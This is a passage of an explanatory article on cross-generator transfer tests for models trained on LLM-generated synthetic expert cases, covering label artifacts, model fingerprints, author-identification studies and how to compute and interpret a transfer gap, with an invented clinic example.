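# Cross-generator transfer tests for models trained on synthetic expert cases

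## What problem does a cross-generator test address?

A cross-generator transfer test checks models that learn an expert's judgment from invented cases written by a large language model. The judgment may be a diagnosis, a legal assessment or a verdict on a piece of scientific work. A model trained this way can score well by picking up that language model's writing habits while learning little of the judgment. The test looks for this by evaluating the model on cases written by a different language model.

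The *generator* is the language model that writes the training or test cases. A *model family* is a group of models from one developer that share a base model, data or training recipe. A *synthetic expert case* is a model-written case (a patient summary, a fact pattern, a flawed review) together with the judgment an expert should reach about it.

### Why developers synthesise cases, and how

In medicine, the main reason for using synthetic cases is privacy. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) explain in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* that text with no real patient behind it can be shared without the consent and de-identification that real conversations require. Synthetic text is also cheap, because a developer who decides the correct answer before generating a case does not have to pay a specialist to label it. A developer can also generate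 two hundred cases of a condition that a hospital sees once a year.

The rarity argument is weaker than it seems. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026) lists conflicting diagnoses and adverse events as hard to generate reliably, and warns that synthetic notes may drift towards average cases. Apartsin and Aperstein concede that a generator has seen the fewest examples of these rare conditions and is most likely to stereotype them. Two hundred synthetic rare cases may therefore all repeat the same stereotype.

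The developer usually picks a label, prompts a generator for a case that fits it, filters out the failures and trains a model on the remaining cases. Each case then has a *label by construction*, meaning that the correct answer was chosen first and the generator was instructed to write a case with that answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used a basic version of this procedure in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo to imagine being a film reviewer, asked it for reviews with a given sentiment, and periodically asked for more diverse ones. They did the same for nine other tasks, with 3,000 texts per label, and trained small classifiers on the results.

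Clinical pipelines are more elaborate. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding*, Cook, Wyatt and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that assigns billing codes to clinical notes, which is skilled and error-prone work for people. They drew a diagnosis code at random, had a model add plausible companion codes and write a note around them, and then ran a second labelling pass that tied codes to particular lines of the note. For procedure codes, they dropped any note left with no valid code. Training on the resulting data raised Llama 3 70B's F1 score on exact diagnosis codes from 0.18 to 0.70 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong codes), but the test notes came from the same pipeline as the training notes.

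This is normal practice. Only one of Apartsin and Aperstein's thirteen case studies, the one on medication questions, reports its result on text that real patients wrote.

### An invented example

A hypothetical clinic wants a model to read a short patient summary and say whether the patient needs a same-day referral. The clinic has no records it may use, so its developer uses one generator, A, to write 5,000 urgent summaries and 5,000 routine ones. The urgent summaries include appropriate symptoms, such as chest pain spreading to the arm or sudden loss of vision in one eye. But generator A also writes "of note" in 80% of the urgent summaries and only 4% of the routine ones, while real doctors, in this example, use the phrase in 30% of both.

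A rule that used no symptoms and labeled a summary urgent whenever it contained "of note" would correctly classify 80% of the urgent summaries and 96% of the routine ones, or 88% overall.

The developer then runs the standard check, scoring the model on summaries set aside before training. The rule gets about 88% of these right too, because generator A wrote them with the same habit. On *natural cases*, which arose in practice rather than being written by a person or a model to fit a given label, the rule flags 30% of the urgent patients and correctly leaves 70% of the routine ones unflagged. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance.

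Any held-out score estimates accuracy on the distribution that produced the training cases, and in that distribution the habit does predict the label. Setting aside ten times as many cases only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Apartsin and Aperstein make the same point about clinical text, where synthetic messages can differ from real ones in vocabulary, error patterns or class balance. These differences can worsen a model's performance in ways that a held-out synthetic test cannot detect.

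A trained model would use the chest pain as well as the phrase, and would probably score above 88%, but we could not tell from the score how much it relied on each. In one study in the survey, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages as if from women recovering from a caesarean section, with the severity fixed in each prompt. A model trained on these messages reached 97.5% accuracy on 750 held-out ones, and GPT-4o-mini reached 98% without training on them. The messages may have been clear, or GPT-4o-mini may have classified them correctly because they matched its own way of describing severe cases. A test on GPT-4o-mini's own messages cannot distinguish between these explanations.

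Most of the usual precautions do not help either. Cook and colleagues removed near-duplicate notes, which stops a model from scoring well by memorization but does not remove habits of phrasing. Many pipelines have a second model judge whether each case fits its label. In the invented clinic, that judge or a panel of doctors would rightly approve nearly every urgent summary, because the patients really are urgent. The cases are fine individually, and the problem is how the phrase is distributed across the two groups of summaries.

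A more targeted precaution is to forbid the generator to name the answer. Another study in the survey did this for messages from cancer patients, which had to be classified into one of seven psychosocial responses. A classifier that uses only which words occur, not their order, still scored 0.86 on held-out messages, slightly ahead of a pretrained language model at 0.83. Banning the label's name had therefore left plenty of single words that pointed to the label. This does not prove a fault, because distressed people do use distinctive words.

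### Artifacts and fingerprints

The phrase "of note" in the invented clinic is an *artifact*, a feature that predicts the label because of how the cases were made, and not because an expert would rely on it. A *fingerprint* is a feature that reveals which model wrote a text, whether or not it predicts the label. A feature can be either one without being the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose generator A opens every summary with the patient's former occupation ("a 61-year-old retired teacher"), whether or not the case is urgent. This would help an observer identify A's summaries in a mixed pile, but learning it would not help a model answer the referral question. Suppose instead that every language model on the market tends to end routine summaries with a reassuring sentence. That sentence would help predict the label but not identify which model wrote the summary.

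Artifacts also differ in how widely they predict the label. A *generator-specific artifact* predicts it in one generator's cases but not in cases from other generator families. A *shared artifact* predicts it in cases from every generator tested, but not in real cases. The invented clinic example includes one artifact of each type.

| Feature of a summary | Predicts urgency in A's cases | In other families' cases | In natural cases | Term |
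|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of note" | yes | no | no | generator-specific artifact |
| no reassuring last sentence | yes | yes | no | shared artifact |
| former occupation in the first line | no | no | no | fingerprint only |
| chest pain spreading to the arm | yes | yes | yes | evidence an expert would use |

Real habits will not fit the table this neatly. For example, a phrase that two of five families overuse falls between the first two rows. Whether an artifact counts as shared also depends on which generators the tester included.

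### Two precedents

Computer vision researchers encountered both parts of this problem in 2011. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier to identify which of twelve collections a photograph came from, all of them meant to represent the visual world. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. When they cropped pictures from five collections to show only cars, it was right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing, so the collections had identifiable traits even when they showed the same kind of object.

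They then checked whether this mattered for the actual task by training a car classifier on each of six collections and testing each classifier on all six. Average precision, a score out of 100, was 53.4 when training and test pictures came from the same collection and 27.5 when they did not. The Caltech-101 classifier had the largest drop, from 96.9 on its own collection to 26.7 on the others. Their table of results has the same layout as the *transfer matrix* of a cross-generator test, a table of scores with one row per training generator and one column per test generator.

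A drop like this has several possible causes. Torralba and Efros named some of them, including datasets that define the same label differently. Test sets also differ in difficulty. Their "person" classifier, trained on ImageNet, scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 on other collections, partly because two of those collections were easy for almost any classifier. The *transfer gap* is therefore how much better models do on cases from their own training generator than on other generators' cases, after allowing for difficulty and data quality.

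Their paper touches on the harder half of the problem. They observed that photographers tend to take pictures of an object in similar ways, so different collections might share the same bias. Almost every mug in Google's image search results had its handle on the right. A detector that recognized only mugs with right-hand handles could work across such collections and still fail in a kitchen.

The other precedent concerns people writing text to fit a given label. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or neither. To build a large dataset for it, researchers showed paid crowd workers a premise and asked for one hypothesis of each kind, so the labels were set by construction, with humans as the generator. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language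 Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67% of the time, although without the premise it should have done no better than always guessing the most common label, which gives 34%.

To contradict a caption, the workers tended to use "nobody" or "no", or to say that somebody was sleeping. To write something that must be true, they used more general words, such as "animal" for "dog" or "outdoors" for "beach". Gururangan and colleagues noticed that the example in the workers' instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", so the instructions may have taught them this habit. A prompt could have the same effect on a model. The researchers also doubted that filtering would fix the problem, because deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mainly under the other two labels, where it would become a new clue.

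A *partial-input test* trains a model on cases stripped of information that the judgment requires, and a score above chance reveals artifacts in the data. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran this test on ten inference datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, and the model beat always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains came on the datasets where people had written hypotheses for a given label. The model did no better than guessing the most common label on three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs. One exception to this pattern was a dataset that software had assembled from older annotations, which also showed a gain of 21 points.

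Their measure of a "give-away" word is easy to apply elsewhere. For a word w and a label l it is

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w),

the share of texts containing w that carry the label l. In the invented clinic "of note" appears in 4,000 urgent summaries and 200 routine ones, so its value for "urgent" is 4,000/4,200, or about 0.95. Language models given the crowd workers' instructions leave give-aways of the same kind, as Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, found.

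Testing a model on another dataset does not always remove the advantage it gets from annotation artifacts. In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) tested a model trained only on the hypotheses from SNLI, a crowd-written dataset. It still did better than chance on MultiNLI, a second crowd-written dataset with different premises. It scored at about chance on JOCI, where software produced the hypotheses and people judged them afterwards.

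Zhang and colleagues then reweighted the MultiNLI training data for a model that reads both sentences, so that the artifacts no longer predicted the label. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on SNLI but rose from 41% to 49% on JOCI. Reweighting can lower accuracy for other reasons, but that would not explain the rise on JOCI. Most likely, part of the model's original accuracy on SNLI came from artifacts that SNLI and MultiNLI, both crowd-written, share.

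### The test, and what to ask of it

The direct way to check whether a model learned the judgment is to test it on real cases. Li and colleagues could do this because they chose tasks with real labelled text. When trained on synthetic rather than real text, one of their classifiers scored 6 points lower at sorting news by topic and 41 points lower at detecting humour. A developer who synthesised cases because real ones are private or rare will often have no real test set.

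A cross-generator test needs only more synthetic cases. The tester trains a model on cases from one generator and scores it on cases that generators from other model families wrote for the same task. The tester repeats this with each generator supplying the training cases in turn, then compares each model's score on cases from its own generator with its scores on cases from the others. Apartsin and Aperstein list this among the tests stronger than one on held-out synthetic cases, though they still regard real text as decisive.

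In the invented clinic, suppose a second generator, B, uses "of note" as doctors do, in 30% of both urgent and routine summaries. The rule that scored 88% on A's summaries scores 50% on B's, so the developer finds the problem before it affects any patient. If B instead has the same habit as A, the rule scores 88% on both sets of summaries but still does no better than chance in the clinic. Any such test therefore raises the questions of which habits it exposes and which it misses because every generator in the test has them.

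## Does each model leave marks of its own in the cases it writes?

A cross-generator test depends on models writing differently from one another. Researchers can check this by giving several models the same prompts and testing whether a classifier can learn to identify which model wrote each answer.

### Naming the author

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, tested whether a classifier could tell which of five 2024 chat models had written an answer (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3). They collected 11,000 answers from each model and used 10,000 from each to fine-tune a text classifier, which means training an existing model further on new data. On the remaining answers, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

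They then altered the answers in various ways, training a new classifier each time, to find out where the marks were.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| the whole answer | 97.1% |
| the words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| a paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| a Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| a one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |
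| the formatting, with all text masked | 73.1% |
| the first token (a word or part of one) | about 50% |

Much of the signal is in word choice. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly" and "such as", while Claude used "according to" and used even "the" and "and" sparingly. Sun and colleagues conclude from the rewritten versions that models also leave marks in the content of their answers. The summaries are better evidence for this than the paraphrases, because a paraphrase can keep much of the original wording. Whether the marks are in the content or in leftover wording, a developer who has a second model paraphrase the synthetic cases should not expect the first model's marks to disappear.

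Changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word, has very little effect on the marks it leaves. When Sun and colleagues varied them for one Llama model, a classifier could tell two settings apart at most 59.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Raising the temperature, one of these settings, may produce more varied cases, but they still carry nearly the same marks. Four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model were easier to tell apart, at 59.8% against 25% for guessing, though still much harder than models from different developers. This is a good reason to take the test cases from a different model family rather than from a larger model in the same family.

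### Newer models and tighter briefs

The marks have not faded in newer models, at least for the largest developers. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues asked general-purpose models to name the source of stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models, without giving them examples or a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some of the habits that it and other models cited would matter in a case file. For example, GPT models tend to flag gaps in the evidence and leave out specifics, while Gemini models invent named sources and quotations.

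For the other eight developers, even the best model was right only 35% of the time. Three of the models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. The familiarity of Claude's name could explain part of this result, but the models' explanations also cited traits typical of Claude, such as dry wit. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports that developers trained Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on Claude's outputs. Claude and Kimi K3 may share writing habits despite coming from different developers, so a small transfer gap between them would be weak evidence that a model had learned the judgment.

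All of this concerns fairly free writing, whereas a prompt for an expert case may fix the diagnosis, symptoms, length and layout, leaving the generator fewer choices. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Its classifier identified which of eight model families had written an answer 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Its accuracy was still 56% after the answers were paraphrased and stripped of formatting, capitals and punctuation. But when the classifier was trained on some collections of prompts and tested on another, its accuracy ranged from 95% on arguments and advice to 39% on combining given sources and 36% on rewriting a given text.

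A clinical note written around a list of billing codes is probably closer to the last two. A classifier trained on that kind of task might do better than 36%, which is already almost three times the rate expected from guessing. Still, the 97% is not a reliable estimate for synthetic expert cases.

### Do the marks survive training?

Developers need to know whether a model picks up these marks from the text it is trained on. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen model, one on answers by Llama and the other on answers by Gemma. A classifier could tell the two copies' own answers apart 98.9% of the time.

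Habits show easily in the prose those copies write, but a model that judges cases may output only a label and a probability. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found traces of synthetic training data even in such outputs. (An "artifact" here is a finished product, such as a classifier or a chart.) The auditor tries to tell whether a classifier was trained on synthetic text without seeing its training data. To do this, the auditor builds twenty classifiers for the same task, ten trained only on real text and ten on partly or wholly synthetic text, and runs each on 200 synthetic texts. Those trained on synthetic text tend to be more confident in the correct label, so the auditor picks the confidence level that best separates the two groups and applies it to the classifier under audit. This gave the right verdict 87% of the time across three tasks: classifying film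 reviews by sentiment, classifying news by topic and detecting spam.

That figure is weak evidence about any particular generator, because the audit mostly worked even when the auditor's synthetic texts came from a different model than the training data. This suggests that many models share some of the marks. A second method, which needs access to the classifier's internals, gives stronger evidence. On the film reviews, it identified which of four language models had supplied the training data 94.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing.

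So a generator's marks can survive in a model that only assigns labels, even when that model is accurate. Wu and colleagues set up the comparison so that classifiers trained on synthetic text were about as accurate on real text as those trained on real text.

### Asking one generator to imitate another

A 2026 experiment suggests that a developer with access to only one generator would get a poor substitute for a second set of cases by asking it to write like a different model. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered 1,000 prompts while imitating one of the other two. In half of the conditions the prompt named the model to imitate, and in the other half it showed three of that model's answers without naming it. The experimenters removed explicit mentions of identity from the answers, used them to fine-tune three other models, which produced 36 fine-tuned versions, and asked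 each one which model it was.

The fine-tuned models named the model family that actually wrote their training answers 17.7 percentage points more often than copies trained on human answers did. They claimed to belong to the family that the writer was imitating only 0.3 points more often than copies trained on the same writer's ordinary answers did, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

A model's answer when asked its name is an odd thing to measure and is quite different from a clinical judgment. The 17.7 points also depend on the comparison with models trained on human answers, because that training made them less likely to name their own family at all. The experimenters' analysis of writing style is more useful here. Their classifier correctly identified the author of ordinary answers 82% of the time. On imitations, its scores moved 13.7 points towards the imitated model, and showing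 examples worked much better than naming the model (21 points against 6). On new text by the fine-tuned models, the scores moved 10.6 points, but in 35 of the 36 fine-tunes the classifier still gave the real writer the highest score.

One generator can only partly imitate another. Suppose generator A writes the training cases, then writes the test cases in the style of generator B. The test cases will keep many of A's habits, and a model that relies on those habits will score better on them than on cases written by B. The transfer gap will look smaller than it is, so a tester needs cases that B itself wrote.

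### How a fingerprint becomes an artifact

A mark left by a generator, such as generator A's tendency to open cases with the patient's former occupation, raises a model's score only if it appears more often with some labels than with others.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for a single feature F. With equal numbers of urgent and routine summaries, the best rule that looks only at F has an accuracy of

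1/2 + |p(F | urgent) − p(F | routine)| / 2,

where p(F | urgent) is the share of urgent summaries that contain F. For "of note" in generator A's summaries, this gives the 88% from before. If A mentions the former occupation in 90% of both kinds, the difference is zero and the accuracy is 50%.

Suppose the developer writes a separate prompt for each class. The urgent prompt asks for a full history of a patient who must be seen today, and the routine prompt asks for a short note about a minor complaint. Generator A mentions the former occupation in 90% of full histories but only 30% of short notes. Whether a case mentions the occupation now predicts its label 80% of the time. Generator A's habit is the same as before, but the separate prompts have made it correlate with the label.

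A second generator that never mentions occupations would expose this, because the rule would label all of its patients routine and score 50%. It would not expose the difference in length, because any generator given these two prompts will write longer summaries for urgent patients. A model that relies on length will therefore do well on every family's cases.

Separate batches can have the same effect with no difference in the prompts. A developer might generate the urgent cases in March and the routine ones in June, after the provider has replaced the model. Or the developer might pay for a large model to write the difficult class and use a small one for the easy class. Telling the authors apart is then the same task as telling the labels apart, and the author-naming results become label accuracies that need no medicine at all:

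| Who wrote the two classes | Label accuracy from style alone |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.3% |
| the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |
| one Llama model at two sampling settings | 59.6% at most |

The Llama 3.1 and 3.3 figure is from Modarres and colleagues, and the others are from Sun and colleagues. All the figures are based on answers to general prompts, so tightly specified cases would probably give lower values.

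Most developers would avoid a complete split like this. A partial one is harder to notice. Suppose generators A and B both contribute to each class, and a classifier can tell A's cases from B's with accuracy c, equally well for both. If A wrote a share s₁ of the urgent cases and s₂ of the routine ones, then style alone predicts the label with accuracy

1/2 + (2c − 1) |s₁ − s₂| / 2.

The accuracy from style alone equals c when the split is complete and 1/2 when the shares are equal. Suppose A and B each write half of both classes, and a quality filter then rejects a third of B's urgent cases because the symptoms are too vague. A's share rises to 60% of the urgent cases but stays at 50% of the routine ones. If c is 0.99, style alone now gives about 55% accuracy. The filter worked as intended, but it also gave the model trained on these cases a small clue that has nothing to do with patients.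 Mixing generators to get more varied cases is therefore safe in this respect only if each generator contributes the same share to every class after filtering.

Something like the complete split has happened in practice. Developers often train chat models on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built such pairs to teach models to refuse harmful requests. In one version, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones. The training error fell to almost zero within the first few steps, yet the models remained easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained on pairs they had written entirely themselves. A simple linear classifier could also separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones by a wide margin. Wang and colleagues infer that the models had learned to recognise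 superficial differences in style. The evidence fits that explanation, but GPT-4o's answers also differ in substance, and a model may learn better from its own text.

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) give an earlier and cleaner example in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They trained detectors on a dataset in which ChatGPT had written half of the fake articles and none of the truthful ones. On celebrity news, one of the detectors caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 78% of those written by people. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase truthful articles, and the detectors labelled the paraphrases fake far more often than the originals. Adding truthful paraphrases to the training data, so that ChatGPT's style appeared under both labels, reduced the bias.

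## How is the test run, and how should its numbers be read?

A cross-generator test scores a model on another generator's cases. Most of the work is making the generators' cases comparable. One set may be easier than another or contain more wrong labels, and either difference changes the scores.

### The procedure

Suppose the developer at the invented clinic has access to generators A, B and C, each from a different model family. The test then has seven steps.

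1. Choose the families. They should come from different developers, and none should have learned from another's outputs. Record the exact version of each model, because providers replace them.
2. Write one list of case specifications, each with a label, a complaint, an age and a target length. Within each complaint and each length, make half of the cases urgent and half routine. Give every generator the same list.
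3. Divide the list into training, validation and test parts before generating anything. Otherwise a model could train on A's version of patient 17 and then meet B's version of the same patient in the test, and remembering the patient would look like good transfer.
4. Check that each case fits its label, using the same checker and the same standard for every generator, and have people check a sample. When a generator fails on a specification, let it try again or drop that specification for all of them, so that the sets stay matched.
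5. Train one model per generator, with the same base model, number of cases and settings. Use only the training generator's validation cases to decide when to stop training and how high the predicted probability must be for a summary to count as urgent.
6. Score every model on every generator's test cases and enter the results in the transfer matrix. Three generators give nine scores.
7. Repeat the training with several random seeds, which change things like the order of the cases, and report the spread of the scores as well as the average.

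Sets planned to match can end up different during generation. In *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) had gpt-5-nano write 10,000 student course reviews. Each review had to express an opinion on one, two or three of twenty aspects, such as workload or exam fairness. The output limit cut off 841 reviews, and only 7% of these were meant to cover three aspects, compared with 33% of the complete ones, so an abrupt ending was a small clue to the label. It did little harm here, as the scores barely changed when they retrained without the cut-off reviews.

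Four model families also wrote reviews from the same 150 prompts. GLM-4.6 returned nothing until its reasoning mode was switched off, and it produced only 251 usable labels, while each of the others produced 315. A tester should therefore compare label balance, length and topic again in the finished cases.

### One prompt or several pipelines

The simplest design gives every generator the same prompt and the same list. The sets then differ only in which model wrote them, so a transfer gap is easy to attribute to the generators. But the test will miss artifacts caused by the prompt, such as the difference in length between full histories and short notes.

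Alternatively, separate teams can build separate pipelines, each with its own prompt, list of patients and filter. The sets will share fewer artifacts, so a good score is stronger evidence of transfer, but a bad score is harder to explain. For example, one team might count any sudden severe headache as urgent while another also requires a fever. A model that learned the first team's rule perfectly would then lose marks on the second team's cases.

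A tester with enough money can vary both the prompt and the generator. Two prompts and three generators give six training sets and 36 scores. These scores show separately how much a model gains when the test cases come from its own generator and when they come from its own prompt. A cheaper option is to use one prompt for the matrix and add a single independently built set for testing only. The tester cannot calculate a transfer gap for that set, because no model trained on it, but a model that does well on every other set and badly on this one needs a closer look.

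### Training on one generator or on several

In one-to-one transfer, a model trains on generator A's cases and is tested on generator B's. The reverse run trains on B's cases and tests on A's. In a third design, the model trains on a mixture of cases from every family except one and is tested on cases from the missing family.

Leaving one family out of training suits a developer who already plans to train on a mixture. The score needs a baseline, ideally the score of a second model trained on the same number of cases but with the missing family included. Both models take the same test, so its difficulty does not matter, and the difference between their scores estimates how much training on that family helps.

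Training on a mixture of generators makes good results easier to get because it dilutes each generator's artifacts. For example, generator A often writes "of note" in urgent summaries. If three other generators use the phrase in 30% of both urgent and routine summaries, then an equal mixture of all four has it in 42.5% of urgent summaries and 23.5% of routine ones. The phrase alone then predicts the label 59.5% of the time, down from 88% in A's cases alone, so a model gains much less by relying on it. A good result for the mixture does not show that A's cases would be safe to train on alone, and the developer needs the one-to-one runs to check that.

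### Separating the gap from difficulty

Suppose the clinic's developer gets these accuracies, in percent, for A and B.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 90 | 78 |
| Trained on B | 84 | 80 |

The model trained on A's cases scores 12 points lower on B's cases than on A's. The model trained on B's cases scores 4 points higher on A's cases than on B's, a drop of minus 4. Both models do better on A's cases, so some of the 12-point drop must come from A's cases being easier rather than from the first model having learned A's habits.

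To separate the two, assume that each score is a sum of four parts:

score = mean + training-set quality + test difficulty + own-generator bonus.

Here an easy test set has a positive value for difficulty, and the bonus applies only when the same generator wrote the training and test cases. The drop from A to B is then the bonus plus the amount by which A's test is easier. The drop from B to A is the bonus minus that same amount. Adding the two drops removes the difficulty and leaves twice the bonus:

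bonus = (90 + 80 − 78 − 84) / 2 = 4.

This is the transfer gap, and it is a third of the estimate from the first direction alone. Subtracting the drops shows that A's test is 8 points easier. A's cases are also 2 points better to train on.

Comparing the models on one test at a time gives the same answer. The model trained on A scores 6 points higher than the other on A's test, and the model trained on B scores 2 points higher on B's test. The average advantage is 4 points, and difficulty cannot affect it because each comparison uses a single set of cases.

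The reverse run is essential because the scores 90 and 78 alone don't determine the bonus. It would be 12 if the tests were equally difficult, but it could be zero if the test from A were easier.

With more than two generators, the gap is the average score when the training and test generators match, minus the average score when they differ. This works only for a complete matrix, in which every generator has supplied both training and test cases.

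A third generator is worth adding. With two, there are four scores and four unknowns, so the calculation always fits perfectly and the developer cannot check whether the assumption behind it is reasonable. The 4 points may also be an average of unequal bonuses. A bonus of 8 for A and none for B would give the same table if A's test were 4 points easier, and then only A's cases would need fixing. Three generators give enough scores to estimate a separate bonus for each.

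Adding up points also works badly near 100%, where there is little room left to improve. Suppose training on A gives 99 on A's test and 90 on B's, while training on B gives 97 on A's test and 82 on B's. The formula gives a gap of minus 3 points. On the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches differences near 100%, the gap is plus 0.22. A developer who gets opposite signs on the two scales can't draw a conclusion yet and should write harder test cases. The clinic's gap is positive on both scales.

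A real gap can come from missing medical content as well as from artifacts. Generator A might make every urgent eye complaint a detached retina, while B also includes strokes that affect vision. A model trained on A would do worse on B's strokes because its training cases included none. The remedy is to train it on a wider range of cases. Comparing the cases a model gets right on its own generator's test with those it gets wrong on others should help to distinguish missing content from artifacts.

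### An incomplete matrix

Aperstein and Apartsin ran a cross-generator check on their course reviews. They trained a model on the main collection to detect which aspects a review discusses, then tested it on other sets of reviews and averaged the results over three seeds.

| Test reviews | F1 |
|---|---|
| held-out part of the main collection | 0.277 |
| gpt-5-nano, separate set | 0.376 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.321 |
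| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.318 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.233 |

The model scores 0.277 on its own family's reviews and mostly as high on other families' reviews, so the paper concludes that what the model learned is "generator-invariant".

The 0.277 is a poor baseline, however. Since gpt-5-nano also wrote the main collection, the 0.376 appears to be the same generator's score on a fresh set of reviews. Cleaner labels may explain much of the difference between the two scores. An automated audit by GPT-5.2 found textual support for 77% of the intended aspects in a sample of the main collection, but for 94% when gpt-5-nano wrote from the 150 prompts mentioned above. If the separate test set resembles that second batch, 0.376 is the fairer baseline. Compared with 0.376, the model scores about 0.06 lower on GLM's and Llama's reviews and 0.14 lower on Gemini's.

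The loss on Gemini's reviews is large for this task. A rule that marks all twenty aspects as present in every review scores 0.183 on the main collection, and it should score about the same on the other sets if their reviews also cover about two aspects each. On that assumption, the model keeps around 70% of its lead over this rule when tested on GLM's or Llama's reviews, but only about a quarter when tested on Gemini's.

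Gemini's reviews may be harder to classify because they mention aspects less directly. The model also uses a separate cut-off for each aspect, chosen on the main collection, and these cut-offs may not suit Gemini's style. Wrong labels are an unlikely reason, because the auditor rated Gemini's labels as more accurate than gpt-5-nano's.

A reverse run would help to settle this. If a model trained on Gemini's reviews scored x on Gemini's test and y on gpt-5-nano's, the gap would be

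(0.376 − 0.233 + x − y) / 2,

which is zero only if y is 0.143 higher than x. Aperstein and Apartsin trained only on the main collection, so nobody knows x or y. A cheaper though weaker check on difficulty would be to prompt an untrained model to label every test set. They report this only for the main collection, where models from four families scored between 0.239 and 0.267.

So the results support the claim that the model does not depend entirely on habits peculiar to gpt-5-nano, because most of its lead remains on GLM's and Llama's reviews. The term "generator-invariant" is too strong while the Gemini result is unexplained. Even equal scores on all four generators' reviews could come from a habit that the generators share.

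Their other main check, retraining on shuffled labels, also leaves open the possibility that the model relied on artifacts. F1 fell to 0.182, about the same as marking every aspect present, which shows that the original model was using the text and not just the frequency of each label. But shuffling breaks the link between artifacts and labels as thoroughly as it breaks the link between real evidence and labels, so F1 would fall in the same way for a model that relied on artifacts.

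A separate experiment tested transfer to human text. On nine aspects that match those in an existing collection of student feedback, the model trained on synthetic reviews scored 0.409 on synthetic reviews and 0.402 on human ones. A model trained on human reviews scored 0.767 on the same human test, so the synthetic-trained model fell far short of an achievable score even though its own score dropped by only 0.007 between the two tests. On a second collection, the scores were 0.448 for synthetic training and 0.751 for human training. The synthetic training used only gpt-5-nano's reviews, so the experiment cannot show whether a generator that transfers well to other generators also transfers well to human text.

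### How many cases, seeds and families

Suppose each test set at the invented clinic has 500 summaries. At around 83% accuracy, each score has a standard error of 1.7 points. The gap combines four such scores and halves the result, so its standard error is also about 1.7. The clinic's gap of 4 could therefore plausibly be between 1 and 7. With 100 summaries per set, the standard error is 3.8 and the same gap is indistinguishable from zero. These standard errors are probably a little too large, because two models tested on the same cases tend to fail on the same ones. Resampling the test cases many times and recalculating the gap each time accounts for this.

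Training also adds noise, which can obscure the results of small experiments. In *SynthSentry*, Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) built a tool that flags collections of text containing machine-written material. This task differs from expert judgment, but the test is similar. Part of the tool's score depends on how much three small language models disagree about a document. To hold out a generator's family, they removed any of the three models that belonged to it. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen machine-written document higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 is guessing).

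Holding out the family changed AUROC by +0.017 for one generator, +0.031 for another and −0.080 for a third. Each test compared 12 clean documents with 12 generated ones, using two seeds. Results from the two seeds differed by 0.05 to 0.15, as much as the changes or more. Myakala and colleagues say they cannot tell the changes from noise. With 12 documents on each side, an AUROC of about 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.07, before counting variation between seeds.

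Their result for the fourth generator changed by exactly 0.000 because none of the three scoring models belonged to its family. With nothing to remove, they had run the same calculation twice, so the zero is not evidence of perfect transfer. A tester could make a similar mistake by holding out one model and leaving its sibling in the training mixture.

More cases and seeds make the estimate more precise only for the generators in the test. A developer usually wants to know about other generators too, and for that the sample size is the number of families. Suppose three families have own-generator bonuses of 1, 4 and 10 points. The average is 5, but if we treat the three as a random sample of families, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to 16. Writing 10,000 more cases with the same three models would barely narrow it. Families are not really a random sample either, since some are trained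 on others' outputs, so six families may amount to only four independent ones. Reporting each family's bonus is more honest than reporting a single average with a narrow margin of error.

### Kinship between the student and a generator

The model trained on the cases, often called the student, usually starts as a developer's base model. It may therefore be related to one of the generators, which can affect how well it learns from that generator's text.

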